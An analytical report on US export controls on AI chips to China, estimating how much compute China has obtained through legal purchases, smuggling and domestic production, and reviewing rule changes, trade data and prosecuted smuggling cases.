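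The trade codes for chips alone greatly understate the American share of chip imports. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production. World chip exports were around $800 billion in 2023, so that would be roughly $120 billion, but the United States reported only $40 billion. Most of the missing chips presumably arrived inside phones, computers and servers. United Nations trade data also treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate places, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong counts as an export twice.

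The other approach starts from what chip companies earn. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue among chip models to estimate how many of each it sold, and compares the totals with Nvidia's statements about sales of its two recent generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell. It then assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. China is one of the easier cases because Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the controls, and Chinese companies bought nearly all of them.

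Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor guide to where its chips go, because its accounts for the year to January 2025 sort sales by the customer's billing address. Customers with Singapore addresses made up 18% of revenue, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2%, because companies handle their invoicing there while the chips go elsewhere. The difference is not a measure of smuggling, since the chips may have gone to an American company's data centre. Even a correct delivery address may not be where the chips finally run, because Nvidia's immediate customer is often a server assembler.

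A third method counts machines already in place. In Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. The underlying study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), reports limited coverage. The Federal Reserve (2026) also used Epoch AI's data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they include only systems that researchers could verify. The think tank IFP also puts the American share at roughly 75%.

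If researchers missed more machines in China than elsewhere, China's true share in May 2025 was above 15%. That makes the newer customs-based figure of only 10% odd. China's share may have fallen as American companies bought enormous numbers of chips in 2025 and 2026, or one of the two methods may assign a lot of compute to the wrong country. The American share is within a few percentage points across all three sources.

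### From allegations to an estimate of smuggling

Epoch AI's sales-based count leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to add them, and covers chips and servers physically moved into China through the end of 2025. It makes one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

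The first estimate starts from twelve cases found in indictments and journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, but two cases account for almost 90% of the compute. About 141,000 H100e come from the case against employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and about 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Megaspeed figure covers chips that are unaccounted for, which may not be in China. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of 86,000, leaving 50,000 missing.

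Epoch AI then adjusts the total in two directions. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate. It also assumes that only about a quarter of the smuggling has come to light. The basic formula is

smuggled compute = (alleged compute × accuracy) / detection rate

The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The median is about 25% in both, so the difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate. The table applies the formula to the 282,000 H100e in the case list.

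| Detection rate | Allegations divided by the rate | With 80% accuracy as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 902,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 376,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 282,000 |

The published median for this side of the estimate is about 530,000, well below the 902,000 in the 25% row. Most of the difference comes from the two big cases. For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers went to China. The indictment gives an explicit figure of $510 million, though other passages suggest at least half of the total went there. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. Using the midpoints of both ranges reduces the 282,000 to about 190,000. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 then gives roughly 610,000.

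That is still somewhat above 530,000. Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the results. When some of those quantities have lopsided ranges, the median result generally differs from the product of the medians. If 80% really is the top of the detection range, the lopsidedness lowers the median result.

The detection rate matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. Epoch AI based its rate partly on tax evasion, about 25% of which is detected, and corporate fraud, about 33% of which is. It argues that smuggling should be easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But a 25% detection rate implies that undetected smugglers moved three times as much as known ones, which would take several more operations the size of Supermicro's alleged one. If large schemes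 are easier to detect than small ones, the share of smuggled compute detected should be higher than the share of smugglers detected, and the estimate of total smuggling would fall.

### The resale market and the combined figure

The second estimate uses journalists' reports of banned chips on sale in China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses such reports to estimate a range for the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) and for the number of chips each one sells (204 to 12,000 a year). If both numbers follow a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, the medians are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year in total.

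Some buyers arrange their own imports without a vendor, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through this market. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips for 2024. The estimated total is higher than this because a few very large vendors raise the average. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range for the number of vendors to 20 to 200 and allowed for much bigger sellers during the months when the H20 needed a licence. The median estimate for the two years combined is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

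Brokers could inflate this estimate. If one dealer sells a server to another, who then sells it to the final user, both may report the sale to a journalist. Stores may also advertise chips they don't have.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the one based on indictments. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock of AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

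Averaging the draws can raise the median and narrow the interval. If two estimates are each equally likely to be 300,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million, each has a median of 500,000. Drawing a number from each gives nine equally likely pairs, and the median of their averages is 900,000. The chance of getting 1.5 million falls from a third to a ninth. This is why the published median is close to the higher of the two estimates and the combined interval is narrower than either original.

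The published interval is probably too narrow, because the two estimates share some evidence and their errors may not be independent. Three of the larger named dealers appear in both lists of evidence, so if the press exaggerated one of those dealers' sales, both estimates would be too high. Epoch AI also acknowledges that some chips in the Financial Times' reporting on the resale market may be the same ones as in the Supermicro indictment. The median would still be between 530,000 and 700,000 under any sensible way of pooling the two estimates.

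### How independent the other estimates are

Two earlier estimates of smuggling are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds an estimate for 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100e. Most of the figures in the table come from a comparison in Epoch AI's report.

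| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | taken from CNAS | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | no estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS number for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor counts and its usual range of sales per vendor from CNAS. Both 2025 estimates use the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in smuggled chips and the Supermicro indictment. News of the indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The three intervals overlap, but one would expect that from researchers who share a method and sources.

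Much of the disagreement is about which chips people smuggled. ChinaTalk treated CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 as 140,000 H100e. Epoch AI converts the same estimate into only 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips in it were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's computing power. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were from the Blackwell generation, each with around 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share.

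Counts based only on documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that government records and trade data explicitly mention, and smugglers have little reason to write the model number on the paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, and found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in six months of Chinese purchasing records. The $13.4 million is about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case, and C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly too low.

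### The gap in Malaysia's records

Mirror data, the exporter's and importer's separate records of the same trade, provide a check that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Each shipment should appear in both records, so a large difference needs explaining. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), regards the gap of more than $3 billion as consistent with smuggling.

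Smuggled servers can appear in China's records because selling these chips inside China is legal, so an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than an exporter in Malaysia does. An exporter who declares an AI server correctly risks attracting attention from American officials. In October 2026, for example, Malaysian customs officers at an airport free trade zone seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million that someone had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press report *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials did not name the destination.

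There are innocent explanations too:

- **Country of origin.** China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sends them on to Shenzhen, China records Malaysia and Malaysia records Hong Kong.
- **Transit.** Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's ordinary export statistics. Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips to leave the country only in July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.
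- **Prices.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and the Chinese buyer may pay a middleman's markup.

Freight and insurance usually add no more than about a tenth, so they explain very little of the gap. Even if every server doubled in price, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, leaving $2.6 billion unexplained. Country of origin is the best innocent explanation, because Malaysia makes servers and H20 servers were legal to sell to China until April 2025. If Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore include a matching amount of servers bound for China, the gap is mostly due to bookkeeping.

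In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of AI servers corresponds to 141,000 H100e. If the whole $3.2 billion gap instead consisted of AI servers at those prices, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for all smuggling. If the Chinese import values include a 100% markup, only $1.3 billion would be missing at the original prices, or about 73,000 H100e. These chips can't be added to Epoch AI's figure, because some of them may be the same ones that prosecutors and reporters have described. Smuggling through Malaysia could also exceed the gap, since servers that smugglers mislabel on both the export and import declarations don't appear in it.

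### Legal purchases, Chinese chips and TSMC's dies

Smuggled chips are one of several sources of Chinese compute. ChinaTalk added up all of them through roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
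| Chips that Chinese users rent abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

The count of legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Those purchases include about 198,000 A100s from before the October 2022 rule, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s from the year before BIS banned them, and 1.5 million H20s. The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips but only about half of the compute measured in H100e, a unit that understates the H20's usefulness for running trained models.

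The figure for rented compute is the least certain in the table. Without it, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. That is close to the 10% in Epoch AI's database, but the two aren't fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came out at about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If that counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

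Huawei supplies most of the compute from Chinese companies. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, together worth about 700,000 H100e. Another nine companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, add about 204,000 H100e. The conversion uses the chips' advertised speed, which ChinaTalk doubts they reach in practice.

Many of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend chips came from TSMC, which made them for front companies that hid the real customer. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China illicitly had three million chips made at TSMC. A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would need about 1.9 million. TSMC could therefore have supplied all of them, although the Chinese foundry SMIC also makes Ascend dies and nobody outside Huawei knows the mix. If TSMC did supply all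 of them, China's total would stay the same, but about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e counted as Chinese production would be the result of evading the controls, leaving about 204,000 made entirely in China.

Counts of chips made wholly in China are lower. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s, or about four times what China could manufacture domestically that year. Since an H200 has the same computing power as an H100, this implies domestic production of around 250,000 H100e. That is well below the yearly average from ChinaTalk's 904,000 for 2024 and 2025, as expected if many of the earlier chips contained TSMC dies.

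Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Smuggling doesn't change that comparison much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concludes that Chinese companies would need millions of smuggled chips to come significantly closer to the American cloud giants. Smuggled chips matter far more as a share of China's own compute. China had roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own production, according to Epoch AI's sales data, which cover Huawei and Cambricon but not Alibaba or Baidu. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the bottom of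 the smuggling interval (290,000 H100e) and most of it at the top (1.6 million).

### What a causal claim would need

Estimating the controls' effect from these counts requires an assumption about how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The table shows several such assumptions applied to the 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

| Share that Chinese users would have had | Their compute without controls | Loss, counting only chips in China | Loss, counting rented chips too |
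|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 million | 0.2 million | a gain of 0.8 million |
| 15% | 3.0 million | 1.2 million | 0.2 million |
| 20% | 4.0 million | 2.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 25% | 5.0 million | 3.2 million | 2.2 million |

The estimated effect of the controls on China's chip supply can be anything from a large loss to a gain, depending on how many chips China would have bought without them, which can't be counted. The American boom in AI data centres came after 2022 and would have reduced China's share of sales even without controls, so its share before October 2022 is only a starting point for that estimate. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases of American chips, and it might have done so anyway to protect Huawei.

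The table also assumes that the controls did not change world production of AI chips. That is reasonable while factories are full and other buyers take the chips that China can't have, but the chips made for those buyers may not provide the same amount of compute. IFP argues that the United States loses more compute than China gains from each H200 sold there, because the same manufacturing capacity could produce a newer and faster chip. If so, the controls raised total compute somewhat, and comparing national shares overstates China's loss.

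The effect of the controls on smuggling is easier to judge, since nobody would pay a smuggler's markup for chips they could buy legally. Nearly all of the 660,000 is therefore a response to the controls, so it should be counted almost in full. The effect on domestic production is much harder to judge, because the controls bring Huawei customers but also, as IFP argues, keep it from making enough chips to serve them. Working out how much of the 904,000 H100e the controls caused or prevented would require estimating how much Huawei would have produced with foreign machines and without a protected market.

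Finally, the counts are comparable only if an H100e represents the same amount of usable compute from every source. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, so a large cluster built from them may be idle more often. None of ChinaTalk's totals subtracts chips that have burned out, and those bought in 2021 and 2022 are the most likely to have burned out. If smuggled and Chinese-made chips deliver less compute in use than legal Nvidia chips with the same rating, the controls reduce China's compute by more than the counts suggest.

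## How shipments moved when the chip rules changed

Comparing sales just before and just after a rule change gives some indication of how many chips China would have bought without the controls. The United States changed the terms of Nvidia's sales to China five times between October 2022 and January 2026, so several such comparisons are possible.

The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* gives monthly imports under three customs codes that cover AI servers, processor boards and related parts. The table uses them to compare imports after three of the rule changes with imports in the same months a year earlier.

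| Rule | Months compared | China and Hong Kong | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | January–June 2023 with January–June 2022 | −30% | −14% |
| October 2023 | January–June 2024 with January–June 2023 | +49% | +44% |
| April 2025 | May–July 2025 with May–July 2024 | +23% | +51% |

China's imports fell about twice as fast as everyone else's after the first rule. After the second, they grew slightly faster than imports elsewhere, even though BIS had just banned the A800 and H800. After the third, they grew less than half as fast as imports elsewhere. In June and July 2025 they did not grow, while the rest of the world's rose by 44%.

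The middle row is less surprising than it looks because the A800 and H800 probably made up only about 8% of China's imports under these broad codes. Losing both chips entirely would barely change the total. The last column also includes chips that China could no longer buy, which exaggerates the gap.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia began selling the A800 in October 2022, the same month as the chip rule, and the H800 late that year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 29,000 A800s and 7,400 H800s in the first quarter of 2023, alongside 57,000 H100s. BIS banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023, and the H20 replaced them about four months later.

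The next table compares the two generations of permitted chips, using unit counts from ChinaTalk and prices from Epoch AI. It assumes that an H800 cost as much as an H100 did in early 2023, about $25,000.

| | A800 and H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | October 2022 to October 2023 | February 2024 to April 2025 |
| Chips | 237,500 | 1.5 million |
| H100e | 155,000 | 220,000 |
| H100e per month | 13,000 | 16,000 |
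| Spending | $4.4 billion | $18 billion |
| Cost per H100e | $28,000 | $82,000 |

Chinese buyers spent more than three times as much per month on the H20 and got only about a fifth more computing power. The October 2023 rule therefore seems to have worked mostly by raising the price of compute, which would not show up in a count of chips or dollars. The price effectively rose less for companies that mainly run finished models, because the H20 is well suited to that work.

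The chip counts depend on China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which Epoch AI estimates at about 19% in the A800 and H800 period and 13% in the H20 period, so any error in those shares would also make the counts wrong.

### Whether permitted chips make the limits futile

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Whack-a-Chip* that limits of this kind cannot work. They studied Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to its project notes, Tencent trained the model on H20s.

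Gupta and colleagues checked this against the training code, which relies on a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that needs a chip of the A100's generation or later, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia enables only on its data-centre products. These requirements rule out most processors, but the H20, A100 and H100 all meet them.

They argue that better software makes up for weaker hardware. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each input, shorter number formats, and software that splits a model across many chips. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the common version of the H100, and memory often limits how large a model a company can train. As these methods improve, chips below any fixed limit become more useful. If BIS lowers the limit, Nvidia designs another chip just beneath it, as it did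 with the RTX 4090D, a graphics card for China. Chinese companies can also use chips they stockpiled, smuggled or rented.

The cycle has since continued. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards below the current limits, for about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The companies mainly want the cards for inference.

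But there are reasons to doubt the evidence about Hunyuan-Large. The claim that Tencent used H20s rests on Tencent's own statement, and a company that owns both legal and restricted chips has a reason to name the legal ones. Gupta and colleagues found that other Tencent projects used A100s and H100s. They also put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is about 15% of the H100's.

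The main reply is that the permitted chips were both weaker and fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly the weakened versions. If all of them had been H20s, they would have matched the computing power of about 150,000 H100s. The RTX PRO 5500 is scarce too. A Reuters source cited by The Indian Express said Nvidia had told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of their orders. Better software does not close this gap, because American companies can use the same methods on more and faster chips.

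Gupta and colleagues are probably right that a performance limit cannot stop a large company from training a good model. But that claim is about what a company can do with its chips, and the limits may still have changed China's supply of compute.

### Buying before a deadline

Gupta and colleagues also predicted that talk of restricting the H20 would lead Chinese companies to stockpile it. The Federal Reserve's figures fit that prediction. Imports of AI-related goods into China and Hong Kong rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, the month before the H20 ban, and then fell to $12.1 billion in April.

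Part of that jump is seasonal, since imports rose by about 50% between February and March in both 2023 and 2024. The same rise in 2025 would have brought the total to about $13 billion, which leaves roughly $5.5 billion unexplained. Nvidia's sales suggest a smaller rush to buy before the ban. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the last ten weeks or so, about $1.9 billion a month, up from about $1.1 billion a month over the previous year. Some of that increase may be ordinary growth in demand.

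Early orders can make a ban look as if it sharply cut supply when it only changed delivery dates. They also complicate the 2023 figures for chipmaking equipment.

Malaysia may have seen a rush as well. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. At the time, companies had until 15 May to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Lennart Heim, a researcher who highlighted the figures, suggested a rush before the deadline, but added that Malaysian companies might be processing the goods before sending them elsewhere.

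The customs heading also includes laptops, and the growth began long before the rule. Exports were $3.4 million in March 2023 and began rising sharply that December, soon after BIS tightened its controls on China. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese companies are major customers of Malaysian data centres, so servers that could no longer go to China may have gone to Malaysia instead.

If the March figure was a rush, exports should have fallen once BIS dropped the rule in May. In the Federal Reserve's data, Taiwan's AI-related exports to countries other than the United States rose from $10.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $14.0 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then fell to $9.4 billion in the second. The drop fits that pattern, but the H20 ban also cut Taiwan's shipments to China in the second quarter, and the published total does not separate the two effects.

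### The H20: banned, allowed, then refused

After the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 on 9 April 2025, Nvidia could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025). This is the clearest fall in the record because the date is exact and the company reported sales of a single product made for a single country.

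Some buyers turned to smugglers. The Financial Times reported that dealers smuggled more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, which together had the computing power of 44,000 H100s because about half were from the more powerful Blackwell generation.

Nvidia had planned to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban, or roughly 87,000 H100e at earlier prices. The reported smuggling therefore equaled about half of a normal quarter's H20 supply in computing power, but only about a seventh in dollars. Smuggling may have replaced a smaller share, because some of it would have happened without the ban, or a larger one, because reporters do not find every dealer.

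In July 2025 the US government reversed its ban on H20 sales to China, and in August it granted licences. Sales stayed low, which suggests that the ban was not the only thing holding them back. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, but the Chinese government told companies to stop buying them, and unfinished chips piled up at a packaging company. Nvidia later reported about $60 million of H20 revenue under the licences. At $12,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the number promised.

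The Chinese government's security concerns included possible back doors or kill switches in the chips, Fortune reported, after American policymakers discussed building such features into chips to prevent smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips contained them. In September the Chinese internet regulator went further and ordered ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition for the missing orders.

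### The H200: licensed, stored and rarely delivered

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, so this decision loosened the controls much more than the return of the H20 did.

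The US government collects the payment as a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The January 2026 rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the quantity the seller ships to American customers.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China started slowly. Nvidia had told Chinese clients it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 from existing stock by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The first licence came only that month and covered small amounts. In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said both governments had cleared sales and Nvidia was restarting production (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). But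 deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. The US allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

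Nvidia sold under $0.9 billion of H200s to customers based in China in the quarter to July 2026, less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In the next quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and then stopped shipping the licensed chips without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. These sales total at most $3.3 billion, or about 130,000 chips at $25,000 each.

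That is a small part of what companies wanted and what the United States allowed. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported licensing data that a House of Representatives committee published for the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The table shows these data alongside the other figures.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies applied to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
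| The United States licensed | 879,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Nvidia's reported sales could cover | at most about 130,000 |
| Reached each of several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 |

The United States rationed sales unevenly. It granted the full requests of Tencent and Baidu, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. After that, the bigger obstacle was the Chinese government, which had not approved large-scale imports by November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The last two delivery figures also come from CNA's report, which cites a July estimate that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in all.

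The Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would cost $12 billion, almost four times the most Nvidia can have sold. Distributors or Nvidia may still own most of them, or the anonymous sources may have overstated the number. The count of 10,000 chips for each of several companies fits Nvidia's revenue better, and suggests that tens of thousands of H200s legally entered mainland China in 2026.

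If all 879,000 licensed chips had arrived, they would have added almost half to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted in China at the end of 2025.

### Demand, supply and the Chinese government

Sales to China can rise after a ban simply because demand for AI chips is growing everywhere. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026. Looking at China's share of that revenue instead adjusts for this growth. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed chips was about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. At the 13% share of the H20 period, it would have been about $14 billion. That probably overestimates sales without restrictions, since much of the growth came from a few American companies whose spending Chinese companies might not have matched.

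National shares are also hard to compare over time because Nvidia (2026) now sorts sales by where the direct customer is headquartered instead of by billing address.

Supply limits how much a licence can increase shipments. When the United States allowed H200 sales to China, Nvidia had already moved most of its production to newer chips. In August 2026 Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double the following year, but that it expected growth of only about 70% because it could not make enough. It also earned lower margins on shipments of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, than on its other sales. Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to send few chips to China, even if the rules allowed more.

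China's own restrictions on American chips are the hardest part to interpret. The government may have wanted to build up its own industry and would have limited the chips anyway, in which case the American controls explain less of the low sales. Or it may have acted because the American rules had shown that the supply was unreliable, which would make its restrictions an indirect effect of the controls. There is evidence for both. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference, which is industrial policy. But the known limits on buying Nvidia's chips date from August 2025, almost three years after the first American ban, which fits the second explanation.

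Chinese chipmakers have gained market share. Tom's Hardware cites estimates by the research firm IDC that Nvidia has 55% of the Chinese market, down from the 95% it claims to have had before the controls, and that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips. The low sales of American chips do not come from a lack of demand, though. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier.

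The November 2026 rule on remote access is too recent to compare shipments before and after it, but Nvidia paused some orders in Southeast Asia within ten days, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

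## Smuggling cases and the capacity to enforce

Chinese buyers who could not get chips under licence could turn to smugglers. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American government announced charges against 17 people, in six investigations, for allegedly smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Court papers contain details missing from customs tables because investigators can get bank transfers, shipping records and private messages. But most of the amounts are still allegations. Some are the value of chips that people bought, others of chips that they tried to export or that reached China, and these values can differ severalfold.

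### The main cases

The best-proved large case is against Hao Global, a Houston company. The company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, with the help of more than $50 million from China.

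Much less than $160 million worth of chips got through. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* gives an estimate of about $50 million, based on court papers, and prosecutors told KEDT (2025) that they had stopped about $100 million more from leaving the country. At $25,000 to $34,000 a chip, $50 million would buy 1,500 to 2,000 H100s.

Officials first stopped some of the Hao Global goods in February 2025, about four months after the exports began, but the wider network may have been much older. In *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025), a BIS agent, alleges that a Hong Kong logistics company behind some of the purchases had been part of a conspiracy since at least November 2023. The alleged conspiracy was therefore at least 18 months old in May 2025, when agents got a tip that pallets of chips were in a New Jersey warehouse. They acted quickly, visiting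 the warehouse two days later and then detaining the goods.

The largest case is against a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents named this company as the final user. Prosecutors give a value for only some of the onward shipments to China, at least $510 million over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that the group used mock equipment to pass inspections.

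The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China or that the other two defendants are guilty. The co-founder pleaded not guilty and was due to go on trial on 2 November 2026, and the manager is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

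No charges have been announced in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of publishing a timeline of their investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

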